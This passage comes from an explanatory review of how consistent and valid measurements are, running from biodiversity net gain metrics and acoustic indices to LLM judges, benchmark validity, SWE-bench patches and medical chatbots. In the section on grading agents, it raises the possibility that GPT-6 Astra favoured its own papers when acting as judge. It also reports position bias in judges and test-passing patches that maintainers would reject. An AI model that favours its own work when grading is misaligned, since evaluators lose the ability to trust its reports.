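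The bird and butterfly tests had the opposite problem, because several features of the study made a relation harder to detect, mainly the small number of sites. The last column of the table gives the smallest correlation that would be significant at the 5 per cent level with one value per site.

| Group | Sites with data | Main records | Smallest significant correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plants | 23 | Species in about 48 small plots per site | 0.41 |
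| Butterflies | 13 | Weekly counts along a fixed route | 0.55 |
| Birds | 8 | Yearly counts along two routes of about 1 km | 0.71 |

These thresholds are only a guide, because Marshall and colleagues used mixed models rather than simple correlations. They had about 1,100 plant plots, and units could differ between plots at the same site. They also had five years of bird and butterfly records, but repeated counts at one site are not independent tests of the metric when the site's unit score stays the same. With eight sites, they could easily have missed a moderate relation with birds.

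The bird and butterfly scores were less precise too. Each was an average of the units at plant plots within 500 metres of a bird route or 100 metres of a butterfly route. Marshall and colleagues call these distances subjective, and some routes ran beside land that they could not enter. Both problems add noise, which would weaken any relation.

Other results make it less likely that small samples are the whole explanation. Marshall and colleagues cite an earlier study in southern England that found no consistent relation between a previous version of the metric and the number of priority species for conservation. Salamanca Leon and colleagues cite further work that found no reliable relation between measures based on habitat area and condition and the invertebrates on the ground, although its samples of 14 and 22 parcels were also small.

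One plausible reason plants follow the metric more closely than animals do is that ecologists largely define terrestrial habitats by their vegetation. Marshall and colleagues note that invertebrates may need several habitats during their lives, or may depend on features that the assessment overlooks or even counts as damage. For instance, an insect that needs two neighbouring habitats gains nothing if one improves and the other disappears.

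The result also depends on which outcome a proxy is tested against. Species richness counts a common weed and a rare orchid equally, and a naturally species-poor habitat can still support rare plants or animals. All the outcomes that Marshall and colleagues chose are also proxies for biodiversity. Marshall and colleagues cite the government's aim of halting the decline in species by 2030, but evidence about plants, though useful for that purpose, cannot replace evidence about birds and insects.

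The study compared different habitats, not the same habitats before and after improvement, so it did not directly test the claim in its title that the metric "enhances" plant biodiversity. Old, undisturbed grassland may have both high scores and many species because it has had centuries to develop. A developer who raises another field's score by changing its management may not gain the same plants.

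The two kinds of evidence also have to be considered together. In the study, researchers calculated the units themselves, using detailed plant records. Ordinary assessments probably contain more error, which would further weaken the units' relation with wildlife. Better training could reduce that error but would not fix weaknesses in the metric itself.

### Do other safeguards make up for a weak proxy?

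In its guide, Defra calls the metric's units "a proxy for biodiversity", tells users to treat them as relative values, and says they are no substitute for expert ecological advice. Laws protecting particular species and sites still apply. Salamanca Leon and colleagues also stress that the metric is only one of several legal instruments and pieces of guidance behind the policy.

Trading rules prevent some bad exchanges that the total number of units would allow. A developer who destroys a habitat of high distinctiveness must replace it with the same type. A habitat of medium distinctiveness must be replaced with one from the same broad group, such as grassland, or one of higher distinctiveness. Irreplaceable habitats, such as ancient woodland, need separately agreed compensation.

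This defence is a persuasive argument against judging the whole policy by one correlation, but it does less to justify the 10 per cent figure. The trading rules apply only until the developer has made up for the loss. After that, almost any habitat measured in the same kind of unit can supply the additional gain. Whether that gain benefits birds or insects depends on what the units represent, or on extra measures for those species. Marshall and colleagues expect the 10 per cent requirement alone to bring small benefits for plants and negligible ones for birds and butterflies.

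Little evidence exists yet about what happens after construction. Natural England's *Biodiversity Net Gain (BNG) Evaluation Report (NECR630)* (2026), which drew on a survey, 14 focus groups and 30 interviews, found that the system was working effectively overall and had encouraged developers to consider ecology earlier. But few developments under the mandatory rules were complete, so the system's effect on nature was hard to assess.

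The Royal Society's *Ecological implications of nature offset markets in England* (2025) warns that the current approach could produce habitats that are smaller, less diverse and in worse condition than those destroyed, and recommends evaluating whether this happens. The comparison with existing wildlife records is evidence of concurrent validity. A test of predictive validity would compare the units promised in a developer's plan with the plants and animals living on the site years later.

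### Acoustic indices: perfect repeatability, modest validity

Software calculates acoustic indices from sound recordings. This removes human judgement from the scoring but solves only part of the problem. One index, for example, measures how quickly loudness changes within each band of pitch, and another measures how evenly sound is spread across the bands. The indices are based on the idea that places with more singing species usually have a more varied mixture of sounds.

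The acoustic indices are perfectly repeatable, but Alcocer and colleagues (2022) reviewed earlier studies and found that their average correlation with measures of biodiversity was only about 0.3. A correlation of 0.3 means that an index accounts for about 9 per cent of the variation in the biodiversity measure. Rain, traffic and loud insects can change an index even when the number of bird species stays the same.

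Sethi and colleagues (2023) tested whether a relation found in one place would hold in another. They paired 8,023 recordings with bird counts that people made at the same points. Neither individual indices nor machine-learning models reliably predicted the number of species across datasets. A high value might correspond to many species in one forest and few in another, so a calibration from the first could be misleading in the second.

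Changes in sound were more informative. Within a dataset, the more the soundscape differed between recordings, the more the bird communities tended to differ. This is plausible even if no particular sound indicates a rich community, because different species make different sounds. Ecologists could use such changes to decide where to look, but they would still need to visit the site or listen to the recordings to learn whether the community had become richer or poorer.

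### Can better observers solve the problem?

Testing both the observers and the proxy itself helps show which causes most of the error. Researchers have done this for the Index of Biodiversity Potential, which French foresters developed to judge how many species a forest could support. An observer scores ten features, including dead wood, very large trees and the variety of native tree species. Some research has examined differences between observers, and some has compared the scores with records of species.

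Ecologists can use the two results together to decide how to improve a proxy. If an index had a reliability of 0.8 and a correlation of 0.3 with the number of beetle species, correcting for observer error would raise the correlation only to about 0.34, so changing what the index includes would make more sense than retraining the people who use it. If the reliability were 0.2, the same correction would raise the correlation to about 0.67, and better training could make a large difference.

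Training can be very effective when there is a definite right answer. McKibben and Frey (2021) studied two chipmunk species that people often confuse in photographs from automatic cameras. They wrote an identification key based on visible features and tested it with photographs of museum specimens of known species. Training raised kappa from 0.75 to 0.95, and accuracy reached 98.8 per cent.

That success is compatible with the English result, in which training made no detectable difference. The chipmunk observers learned a specific key and used it for its intended task, whereas the English analysis compared ecologists who had taken a variety of courses. The tasks also differ. A chipmunk belongs to one species or the other, but one criterion for scrub and neutral grassland is whether the parcel is "a good example of its habitat type", and ecologists told Salamanca Leon and colleagues that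 they found this criterion hard to apply consistently.

McKibben and Frey could also check that training made observers more accurate, not just more consistent. Testing a course on habitat condition in the same way would require sites whose condition had been established independently.

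## How consistent are the graders used in AI evaluation?

The chipmunk researchers could test their observers on specimens of known species. People who use an LLM judge to grade open-ended answers rarely have answers whose correct grade is known, so they usually test the judge by comparing its grades with those of human graders.

### How an LLM judge works

A judge's prompt includes a rubric, a list of criteria such as correctness and style, and specifies the form of the verdict. In scored grading, the judge gives a single answer a score, for instance from 1 to 5. In pairwise grading, it picks the better of two answers or declares a tie. A program then extracts the verdicts and combines them into an average score or a win rate for each model.

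To validate the judge, evaluators usually collect human verdicts on the same items, reduce them to one "gold" label per item, and count how often the judge matches it. The best-known example is MT-Bench, a set of 80 two-part questions with answers from pairs of models. Its creators, Lianmin Zheng and colleagues, reported in 2023 that OpenAI's GPT-4 matched human preferences more than 80 per cent of the time, excluding ties, which was about as often as people agreed with one another. Developers have since replaced GPT-4, but many still validate judges by raw agreement.

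### A test of 21 judges

In *Reliability without Validity*, published in June 2026, Norman, Rivera and Hughes tested 21 language models as judges and collected about 541,000 judgments. They used 2,391 comparisons with experts' preferences from MT-Bench, 350 items from JudgeBench on which one answer is objectively better, and 2,981 pairs of a preferred and a rejected answer from RewardBench.

On MT-Bench, raw agreement was 79 to 85 per cent, similar to the 2023 figure. Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance, was only 0.38 to 0.51. For each judge, kappa was 33.8 to 41.3 points lower than raw agreement.

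Chance agreement can explain only part of the gap between raw agreement of 0.85 and a kappa of 0.48, although Norman and colleagues attribute the gap to it. If the three possible labels (first answer, second answer and tie) are equally common, chance agreement is about one third, and raw agreement of 0.85 would give a kappa of about 0.78. The rest of the gap probably comes from ties, because raw agreement excludes comparisons that people called ties, while kappa appears to include them. A kappa of 0.48 would correspond to raw agreement of about 0.65 across all comparisons, so the judges probably did badly on the ties. RewardBench has no ties, and its best judge had raw agreement of 0.96 and a kappa of 0.90, about what the correction for chance predicts.

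The judges' ranking also depended on the test set. The table shows kappa for five of the 21 judges, with their ranks in brackets.

| Judge | MT-Bench | JudgeBench | RewardBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.51 (1) | 0.84 (2) | 0.90 (1) |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.49 (2) | 0.88 (1) | 0.88 (4) |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.47 (5) | 0.28 (20) | 0.77 (17) |
| Minimax M2.7 | 0.43 (17) | 0.72 (5) | 0.83 (10) |
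| Qwen 3 8B | 0.41 (18) | 0.29 (19) | 0.62 (21) |

The paper's abstract gives the largest change in rank as 14 places, although Llama's ranks in the full results are 15 places apart. On MT-Bench, neighbouring judges differed in kappa by less than 0.01 on average, so a small difference in kappa can produce a large change in rank. But Llama's result on JudgeBench is too poor to be explained by such small differences. A judge can do well on one benchmark and badly on the other because MT-Bench measures whether it shares people's preferences, while JudgeBench measures whether it can recognise a correct answer.

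### Position bias

Position bias is a tendency to favor an answer because of where it appears in the prompt. To detect it, an evaluator shows the judge answer X followed by answer Y, then repeats the comparison with Y first. A judge that picks X both times is responding to the answers rather than their order, while one that picks X and then Y has chosen the first answer each time.

Norman and colleagues define the size of the bias as

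position bias = |P(first answer wins) − 0.5|

An evaluator can measure position bias by having a judge compare each pair of answers in both orders, so that differences in quality cancel out. Suppose a judge compares 100 pairs this way. It picks the same answer both times for 80 pairs and whichever answer comes first for the other 20. The first answer wins 80 + 40 = 120 of the 200 comparisons, or 60 per cent, so the bias is 0.10 (0.60 minus the 0.50 expected without bias). If the evaluator reran all 200 prompts unchanged, the judge could give the same verdicts and so have perfect reliability between runs despite this bias.

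An AI judge can grade consistently across runs and still favor answers because of the order in which they appear. Qwen 3 8B had a test-retest reliability of 0.992 on MT-Bench and a position bias of 0.192. Gemini 2.5 Flash had a reliability of 0.988 and a bias of 0.125. Norman and colleagues call this combination of high reliability and position bias the consistency-bias paradox. Claude Opus 4.6 had a lower reliability, 0.958, but a bias of only 0.004.

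The published biases don't quite fit the formula. Without ties, the bias cannot exceed half the share of pairs on which the verdict changes when the answers are swapped. That share was 19 per cent for Qwen on MT-Bench. The calculation may have counted ties as wins for neither answer, which would make a judge that often declares ties look biased. The share of changed verdicts is easier to interpret. On JudgeBench, Qwen changed its verdict on 37 per cent of pairs when the answers were swapped, although its reliability between runs was 0.979 when the order stayed the same.

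Norman and colleagues propose five checks before anyone relies on a judge:

1. Report kappa or Krippendorff's alpha alongside raw agreement, and treat the corrected figure as the main result.
2. Show every pair in both orders and report the position bias.
3. Run the judge at least three times on the same items, making sure that the system generates new verdicts instead of returning stored ones.
4. Use at least two test sets, one based on preferences and one on correctness.
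5. If reliability between runs is above 0.95, confirm that position bias is below 0.10 before calling the judge reliable.

These checks take little effort, and the second would have identified both biased judges, but they detect only one kind of bias. The study also tested whether judges favored longer answers. It found almost no effect, with correlations below 0.011 for all 21 judges, though it used only one set of instructions.

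### Does a judge repeat its own verdicts?

Norman and colleagues ran every judge at temperature 0. Temperature controls how randomly a model chooses its words, and at 0 the model picks the most likely word each time. In *Rating Roulette*, Haldar and Hockenmaier (2025) left the randomness on and ran three open models as judges, three times each with identical prompts. On MT-Bench, Krippendorff's alpha between a model's own runs was 0.27 for Llama 3.1, 0.51 for a version of DeepSeek-R1 and 0.56 for Qwen 3. Even Qwen 3 gave the same verdict in all three runs for only 61.3 per cent of the comparisons.

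Haldar and Hockenmaier tested turning off the randomness as a remedy on SummaC, a benchmark in which the judge decides whether a summary is consistent with the original article. The table shows balanced accuracy (the average of sensitivity and specificity) against human labels.

| Judge | Alpha between runs | Single run | Randomness off | Majority of three runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 | 0.33 | 59.1% | 58.4% | 61.4% |
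| DeepSeek-R1 | 0.63 | 69.8% | 69.3% | 72.3% |
| Qwen 3 | 0.79 | 79.4% | 79.2% | 80.6% |

Turning off the randomness appears to make judges repeatable without making them more accurate. Haldar and Hockenmaier conclude that it makes them worse, but the drops are no larger than the normal variation between runs. Taking the majority of three verdicts raised accuracy by 1.2 to 2.5 points because it cancels some of the noise, whereas turning off the randomness only makes a judge repeat one verdict, whether right or wrong.

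Consistency also depends on the question. For *Measurement Without Validity*, William Caban and three language models each classified 55 papers on AI evaluation. When they identified the agreement statistic a paper reported, which is printed in the paper, the four raters had an alpha of 0.83, and each model gave nearly the same answers across five runs. Alpha fell to 0.54 when they assessed whether the statistic suited the study's design, which takes judgement. The models also had to quote the sentence behind each classification, and 8 to 10 per cent of their quotations did not appear in the paper.

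### Prompts, scales and rubrics

A judge that repeats its verdicts may still change them when an irrelevant detail of the prompt changes. Choi, Park and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnosing the Reliability of LLM-as-a-Judge via Item Response Theory*, tested this by adding typing errors, inserting line breaks or substituting synonyms. They analysed the scores with item response theory, a family of statistical models that examiners use to separate the difficulty of questions from the ability of students. In their model, the probability that an answer gets a score of at least k is

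P(score ≥ k) = 1 / (1 + exp(−α(θ − β_k)))

Here θ is the quality of the answer, β_k is the quality at which the judge has an even chance of giving a score of k or more, and α is how sharply the judge separates better answers from worse ones. Each version of the prompt has its own α and β_k, but θ is the same for all of them, so we can attribute differences between versions to the prompt rather than the answer.

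Choi and colleagues require an AI judge to pass two tests before they compare its scores with people's. First, the spread of quality among answers with the same score must vary by less than 10 per cent between versions of the prompt. Second, at least 70 per cent of the variance in estimated quality must reflect real differences between answers. They tried seven models as judges of five aspects of a conversation, such as naturalness and coherence, and only two of the 35 combinations passed both tests.

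They interpret failure on the second test as a sign that the model lacks the basic capability to judge. Zhu objects that this figure depends partly on the answers in the sample, just as an intraclass correlation depends on how much the trees in a stand differ. The results support the objection. All seven models scored between 0.34 and 0.53 for understandability, which they rated yes or no, even though most passed easily on other qualities. This is most likely because nearly all the conversations were understandable, which left little variation for any judge to detect.

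The numerical scale can also affect how well graders agree. In *Grading Scale Impact on LLM-as-a-Judge*, Li, Zhao and colleagues (2026) had 12 graduate students and six language models score 150 items on scales of 0 to 5, 0 to 10 and 0 to 100. Fractions were allowed, so raters could in principle have expressed the same opinion on any scale. The average scores of the students and of the models were each highly reliable on every scale. Agreement between the two groups was lower, and was best on the 0-to-5 scale and worst on the 0-to-10 scale. These results suggest that an agreement figure from one scale may not hold on another. They do not show that everyone should use 0 to 5, because the best scale differed between benchmarks.

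Even when a rubric lists several criteria, the judge may not base its overall verdict on them. In *When Judgment Becomes Noise*, Feuer, Tseng and colleagues (2025) asked four judges to compare answers on correctness, completeness, safety, conciseness and style, and then give an overall verdict. In a regression, the five scores left 26 per cent of the variation in verdicts unexplained for GPT-4o-mini, and as much as 90 per cent for a version of DeepSeek-R1. Scores on most of the criteria also had correlations above 0.93 with one another, so the judges hardly distinguished between them.

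Some of the unexplained variation may be legitimate. The instructions told the judges to consider how much each criterion mattered for the subject, but the regression gave each criterion the same weight in every subject. A judge that sensibly gave more weight to correctness in mathematics and to style in poetry would therefore seem to depart from its rubric. This explanation is less convincing for a judge when 90 per cent of the variation in its verdicts is unexplained. Feuer and colleagues also show that converting the verdicts into Elo ratings, a system from chess, hides the unexplained variation. After conversion, the five scores explained almost all the variation in the ratings, and the ranking looked stable.

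### Grading an agent's work

An AI agent is a model that carries out a task in many steps, for instance by searching files, writing code and running it. If a grader checks every step, small errors can accumulate. Suppose a judge wrongly reports a fault in 2 per cent of correct steps, and its errors are independent. The chance that it reports at least one fault in a flawless piece of work with n steps is

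1 − 0.98ⁿ

If a judge wrongly marks 2 per cent of correct steps as faults, and its errors are independent, the chance that it reports at least one fault in flawless work is 18 per cent for 10 steps, 64 per cent for 50 and 87 per cent for 100. A rule that fails an agent for any fault would reject most long pieces of flawless work. Scoring the share of correct steps is much less sensitive to these errors, since the same judge would give flawless work 98 per cent on average. Averaging does not help if the errors are systematic, as when a judge wrongly treats a certain tool as forbidden and reports a fault every time the agent uses it.

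Errors can also enter at different stages of an evaluation. In *Measurement Without Validity*, Caban proposes that the validity of the whole is at most the product of three parts:

V_total ≤ V₁ × V₂ × V₃

V₁ is how well the tasks represent the ability in question, V₂ is how closely simulated users resemble real ones, and V₃ is the reliability of the grading. If the three are 0.70, 0.80 and 0.75, the limit is their product, 0.42. Caban presents this as a rule of thumb rather than a theorem, and that caution is warranted because the three parts are different kinds of quantity and errors at one stage can offset errors at another. The attenuation bound also depends on the square root of reliability, so grading with a reliability of 0.75 could allow a correlation of up to 0.87 with a perfectly measured outcome.

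In a study that Caban cites, agents that did nothing passed 38 per cent of the airline-booking tasks in one benchmark. In another study, changing the model that played the user moved agents' success rates by up to 9 percentage points. Of the 55 papers Caban surveyed, 26 reported no agreement statistic that corrects for chance. Many agent benchmarks use a fixed rule instead of a judge, which always gives the same result but may be wrong. In one comparison that Caban quotes, a rule that searched for expected text had a kappa of 0.05 with human graders, while a single LLM judge had 0.57 and a panel of three had 0.43. The two human graders had a kappa of 0.84 with each other.

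Judges also grade work that takes agents hours to produce. According to Inc. Russia, a business news site, researchers at Carnegie Mellon University gave nine AI systems 15 open scientific problems and had GPT-6 Astra check each of the 135 resulting papers four times. Scientists always agreed with its verdicts on the direction of the research, but only about two thirds of the time with its verdicts on scientific quality. GPT-6 Astra was also one of the nine systems, and it wrote 11 of the 21 papers in which it found no violations of research integrity. It may have been the best system, but the study can't rule out favoritism without independent grading of all the papers.

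### How well do experts agree?

Most of these tests use human graders as the standard, but papers often don't report how consistent those graders are. Haldar and Hockenmaier cite a survey of 135 papers on generated text, of which only 18 per cent analysed agreement between graders. In SummEval, a collection of graded summaries, agreement between experts rose from a kappa of 0.41 in the first round to 0.71 in the second. A judge could therefore score better or worse depending on which round's grades it was compared with.

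In *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) tried to get reliable human labels for an especially subjective task: choosing the better of two proposals for AI safety research. They recruited ten researchers with six months to four years of experience and had Claude Opus 4.6 write 135 proposals in response to 45 questions. Four researchers scored each proposal from 1 to 5, discussed their disagreements in pairs, and revised their scores.

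Before the discussions, researchers' preferences matched those of colleagues outside their pair 53 per cent of the time, close to the 50 per cent expected from guessing. Afterwards they matched 49 per cent of the time. Agreement was higher when the researcher reported strong confidence, at 59 per cent before the discussions and 68 per cent after, but with only 65 to 76 comparisons in each group, the rise could be due to chance. Baig and colleagues built the final test from confident judgments in which the two scores differed by at least two points. They estimate that another expert would match the labels on these 92 pairs 77 per cent of the time. A stricter method, using only pairs that another researcher had scored in full, gives 83 per cent but covers just 50 pairs.

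The best model, Anthropic's Fable 5, matched the labels 60 per cent of the time, and each model's margin of error was about 10 percentage points. Nearly all the other models scored within the range expected from guessing. Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol scored near chance, although they were among the best models on general tests of AI agents. Baig and colleagues caution that the test has too few pairs to support firm conclusions about which models are better.

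Fable 5 got 69 per cent right on the 74 pairs whose proposals answered different questions, which implies that it got only about a quarter of the other 18 right. Baig and colleagues found that models put too much weight on how directly a proposal answered its question, despite instructions not to. Removing the question from the prompt raised accuracy on those 18 pairs by an average of 17 points across models. Some of the gap between models and experts therefore comes from this bias, which evaluators may be able to correct.

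A commenter on the LessWrong post about *TASTE* objected that neither side had enough time or resources to give a considered opinion. The schedule allowed researchers about ten minutes per proposal, including discussion. A more fundamental problem is that the labels only record which proposals researchers liked. Nobody carried out the proposals to see which produced better research, so a model could match every label and still choose poor projects.

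### When several ratings are reasonable

The selection in *TASTE* removes close calls, which makes the labels more dependable but leaves out cases on which good judges could reasonably differ. *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy* (Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues, 2025) focuses on such cases. Rating indeterminacy means a rater can see more than one rating as correct, often because the instructions are vague or the context is missing. For example, a sarcastic comment may be toxic on one reading and harmless on another.

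Most studies make raters choose a single option. Suppose 100 people rate whether a comment is toxic. Forty think only "toxic" is reasonable, 30 think only "not toxic" is, and 30 would accept either. If the last 30 all choose "not toxic", that answer wins by 60 to 40 and becomes the gold label. Now suppose a judge reflects the same mixture of opinions but chooses "toxic" when either answer is acceptable. It will label the comment "toxic" 70 per cent of the time, and the evaluator will usually mark it wrong, even though it differs from the raters only in how it resolves doubtful cases.

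An evaluator cannot detect the problem from the votes alone, because 100 people with no doubts could also have split 60 to 40. Guerdan and colleagues prove that evaluators can recover information about these doubts only if the instructions tell raters what to do when several options seem right. Evaluators could add a "maybe" option for such cases, or let raters mark every option they consider reasonable. With the second method, 70 per cent of raters in the example would mark "toxic" and 60 per cent would mark "not toxic", and the evaluator could compare both figures with the judge's.

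The rating method can change which model an evaluator selects as a judge. Guerdan and colleagues compared eight models on 11 rating tasks. For toxicity, Claude Sonnet 3.5 came first and Mistral Small came seventh when raters had to choose one option. When raters could mark every reasonable option, Mistral Small came first, and Claude Sonnet 3.5's decisions were 30 per cent less consistent with people's.

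This comparison treats the fuller answers as the truth, which is easier to defend when the judge's users have different aims. The moderator of a children's forum may want to remove any comment that could reasonably count as toxic, while the moderator of a political forum may want to remove only comments that are toxic on any reasonable reading. With the fuller answers, each moderator can test a judge against their own rule, whereas with a single gold label both would have to accept how the original raters happened to resolve their doubts.

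## Do AI evaluation scores predict performance outside the test?

A consistent score may still poorly predict how well a model performs in use. Thomas, Craswell and colleagues (2026) say in *Evaluation Validity in Information Retrieval* that search engine researchers have worked hard to raise their systems' scores but have done relatively little to check how well those scores reflect real quality.

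Among studies of AI models that do make this check, those that compare one test with another can cover dozens of models because another test is easy to run. Comparisons with expert reviewers or members of the public come closer to real use, but the two described here cover only five and three models.

### Commonsense benchmarks and related tasks

In AI research, "commonsense" means everyday knowledge, such as how people react to an insult or what happens to a dropped glass. Gevers and Daelemans (2026), in *Benchmarking the Benchmarks*, examined whether models that do well on commonsense benchmarks also do well on other tasks that need such knowledge. They tested 23 open models, with 1 to 72 billion parameters, on four well-known benchmarks and eight other tasks. The other tasks included recognising sarcasm, following what a character wrongly believes (False Beliefs), and reasoning about a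 series of physical changes (TRIP).

Commonsense scores correlated with performance mainly on False Beliefs and TRIP. The rank correlation between False Beliefs and WinoGrande, a benchmark about what ambiguous words refer to, was 0.88. For four of the other tasks, no positive correlation remained significant after correcting for the number of statistical tests. On a task about what speakers imply, models with higher commonsense scores sometimes did worse.

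A developer who used these benchmarks to choose a model for one of the tasks would often choose badly. On average, the top three models on a benchmark and the top three on a task had, at best, little more than one model in common. Models moved by an average of six places between the two rankings, compared with the 7.7 or so expected if the rankings of the 23 models were unrelated.

General capability may explain much of the relation that did exist. Gevers and Daelemans found that no correlation between a commonsense benchmark and a task remained significant after they controlled for each model's size, family, and scores on tests of grammar, science, logic and mathematics. However, with 23 models and so many controls, a correlation would have to reach roughly 0.5 to be significant, even before correcting for multiple comparisons.

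A second analysis was more favourable to the benchmarks. Gevers and Daelemans predicted the accuracy of each family's models from data on the other five families, first using only size and the control tests, then adding commonsense scores. Adding these scores raised R² from −0.28 to 0.48 for False Beliefs and from 0.04 to 0.45 for TRIP. (A negative R² means the predictions were worse than predicting the average score for every model.) For sarcasm and a task about speakers' emotions, R² was negative with or without the commonsense scores.

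Noise in the tasks probably explains some of the poor results. The emotion task had only 31 items, so a score of 50 per cent has a standard error of about 9 points. But the task on presupposition (the background assumptions of a sentence) had about 200 items, slightly more than False Beliefs, and still had no significant correlation with any commonsense benchmark. Gevers and Daelemans suggest that False Beliefs and TRIP were easier to predict because they resemble the benchmarks more closely.

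They also tested versions of the four benchmarks that other researchers had revised by removing or rewording questions. The revisions did not improve prediction. For WinoGrande, rewording the questions lowered the correlation with False Beliefs from 0.88 to 0.35. Better questions are still useful, but a developer who revises a benchmark needs to check whether its scores predict performance outside the test.

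All eight outcomes in this study are also tests, which limits what a weak correlation can show. Thomas and colleagues point out that when two evaluations disagree, we can't tell which is wrong without separate evidence about the validity of at least one. A weak correlation between WinoGrande and the sarcasm task could mean either that WinoGrande is a poor guide to sarcasm or that the task measures sarcasm poorly.

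### Convergent and discriminant validity

Comparisons between tests can still show whether a benchmark measures the quality it is named for. The psychologists Donald Campbell and Donald Fiske set out the standard approach in 1959. Tests of the same quality should agree with one another (convergent validity) and agree less with tests of different qualities (discriminant validity). Campbell and Fiske also warned that two tests may agree merely because they use the same method, such as multiple-choice questions.

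In *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026) applied these ideas to 53 models and 56 benchmarks. They grouped the benchmarks by the concept each was supposed to measure, such as reasoning, knowledge or social bias. They then left out eight benchmarks that barely separated the models or ranked them unreliably because of how the models formatted their answers.

Benchmarks for the same capability usually ranked models similarly, but so did benchmarks for different capabilities. Desai and colleagues predicted models' answers to individual questions in pairs of benchmarks, once using a single ability score per model for both benchmarks and once using a separate score for each. If two benchmarks measure different things, separate scores should predict better. For a reasoning benchmark paired with a knowledge benchmark, separate scores raised the area under the ROC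 curve by only 0.011 on average. The gain for two reasoning benchmarks was 0.016, so the method distinguished reasoning from knowledge no better than it distinguished two reasoning benchmarks from each other.

The method can detect a real difference between benchmarks. Some benchmarks test whether a model refuses harmful requests, and others test whether it wrongly refuses harmless ones. Models that did well on the first kind tended to do badly on the second. Using separate scores for such a pair raised the area by 0.062. Benchmarks for the same safety concept often agreed only weakly, perhaps because their developers understood the concept differently.

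BBQ is a widely used benchmark meant to measure social bias, but its scores also appear to reflect reasoning ability. In a typical question, Maria and John often go to the gym together, and the model must answer which of them is strong. The correct answer is that there isn't enough information to tell. A model could choose John because of a stereotype or because it reasons badly. On average, BBQ accuracy's correlation with reasoning benchmarks was 0.15 higher than its correlation with other bias benchmarks. This matters because developers often report BBQ accuracy as the only measure of bias when they release a commercial model.

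The way evaluators scored a benchmark also affected its rankings. Desai and colleagues compared benchmarks for reasoning, comprehension and refusal, and used regression to predict how strongly each pair correlated. Using the same scoring format had about twice the effect of testing the same concept (0.275 against 0.138). When they distinguished only between LLM judges and all other formats, the effect of format rose to 0.526 and the effect of concept disappeared. LLM judges may share preferences unrelated to the concept, or writing a free answer may take different skills from choosing an option. The study cannot separate these explanations.

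Desai and colleagues acknowledge that they did not control for general ability, so tests of reasoning and knowledge could correlate highly even if each measured exactly what it should. The results show that current rankings do little to distinguish these capabilities, but they do not show that the capabilities are the same.

### Why two checks on economic benchmarks disagreed

Some newer benchmarks imitate paid work, such as preparing professional documents or handling a bank customer's request with software tools. *One Capability or Many?* examined four of these economic benchmarks alongside eight others, using 96 model configurations, each a model at a particular effort setting. With hypotheses set in advance, the study used two methods to test whether the economic benchmarks measure something that a general score does not. The answer was no under the structural method and mostly yes under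 the predictive method.

The study used factor analysis to look for groups of benchmarks whose scores rise and fall together. To rule out chance patterns, it kept a factor only if it was stronger than the corresponding factor in random data of the same size. One general factor passed easily. The second had a strength of 0.91, well below the 1.57 that random data can produce, so the economic benchmarks did not form a group of their own.

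For the predictive method, the study hid one economic benchmark at a time and predicted its scores from the other eleven. A simple average of the eleven explained 77 per cent of the variance, while summarising them as three factors explained 81 per cent. Using the three factors rather than the average reduced the mean squared error by 0.037, with a 95 per cent interval from 0.019 to 0.055.

These results are compatible because the methods test different things. A school could predict pupils' physics marks quite well from the average of their other marks, but it would probably do better by using their mathematics and history marks separately. That improvement would not mean that physics is a separate kind of ability. The methods also differ in sensitivity. With only 96 configurations, a second factor has to be fairly strong to be distinguished from chance, while a comparison of prediction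 errors can detect a small improvement.

The predictive result is weaker evidence for economic benchmarks than it may seem. Three factors also improved predictions of the eight non-economic benchmarks, by slightly more on average (0.048), so the extra information is not specific to paid work. The improvement appeared with linear methods but reversed with decision-tree methods, although these fitted the economic scores less well. The other three economic benchmarks were also among the predictors. General capability therefore accounts for most of what these benchmarks measure, and neither method tested whether high-scoring models do better work for an employer.

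### Code that passes the tests but not the review

A better outcome is the judgment of someone who will be affected by the result. Thomas and colleagues call assessments "gold" only when they come from people with relevant expertise and a real need for the answer. For a change to open-source software, the nearest equivalent is a maintainer, who decides which changes a project accepts.

SWE-bench Verified is a benchmark of 500 real problems from open-source projects. According to Epoch AI, a model receives a description of the problem and the code as it was before the fix, then writes a patch, or code change. A program then runs one set of tests to check that the patch solves the problem and another to check that everything else still works. The scoring is almost perfectly reliable because running the same tests on the same patch should always give the same result.

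METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, compared these results with maintainers' decisions in *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026). A PR, or pull request, is a proposed change to a project's code. Four maintainers from three projects reviewed 296 patches by five models released between 2024 and 2025, along with 47 human patches that the projects had accepted. The maintainers did not know whether a model or a person had written each patch.

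The maintainers accepted only 68 per cent of the human patches, which shows that the outcome measure is itself unreliable. METR therefore divided each model's acceptance rate by 0.68, so a rate of 34 per cent would become 50 per cent. Acceptance rates averaged 24 percentage points below the test scores after this adjustment and 35 points below without it. Maintainers would have rejected roughly half of the patches that passed the tests.

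Some rejected patches had poor style or ignored the project's standards, which a developer could often fix quickly. Others broke code elsewhere or failed to solve the problem, and the tests had missed these faults.

The size of the gap is uncertain. With only 47 human patches, the 95 per cent interval for the 68 per cent figure runs from about 55 to 81 per cent, and METR's margins of error do not include this uncertainty. The maintainers also worked without their usual automatic checks, and the models could not revise their patches after criticism, as human contributors usually can. METR therefore does not claim that the models were incapable of writing acceptable code. Five models are also too few to tell whether general capability explains any relation between test scores and acceptance.

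Automatic tests can also reject valid solutions. OpenAI notes that tests from open-source projects may be too strict because developers wrote them to check one particular change. Such rejections seem to have been rare in METR's sample. Maintainers looked at patches that had failed the tests for 27 problems and found a valid patch for only one of those problems.

Code can pass review without being useful. In early 2025, METR found that open-source developers worked more slowly when they used AI, although the best models at the time could solve 40 to 52 per cent of SWE-bench Verified problems. METR thinks the gap between test results and reviews makes the slowdown slightly less surprising.

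### Chatbots and medical decisions

People often have to explain a problem to a model before it can help them, and most benchmarks leave this step out. *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (Bean, Payne and colleagues, 2026) reports a randomised study of 1,298 people in the UK. Each person read descriptions of medical problems, such as a sudden severe headache, and imagined having them. They then named conditions that might be the cause and chose a level of care, from staying at home to calling an ambulance.

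The researchers randomly assigned people to use GPT-4o, Llama 3, Command R+ or whatever source they normally used at home, most often a search engine or a trusted website. They also gave the same ten scenarios directly to the models. In a further test, GPT-4o simulated the patient in conversations with each model.

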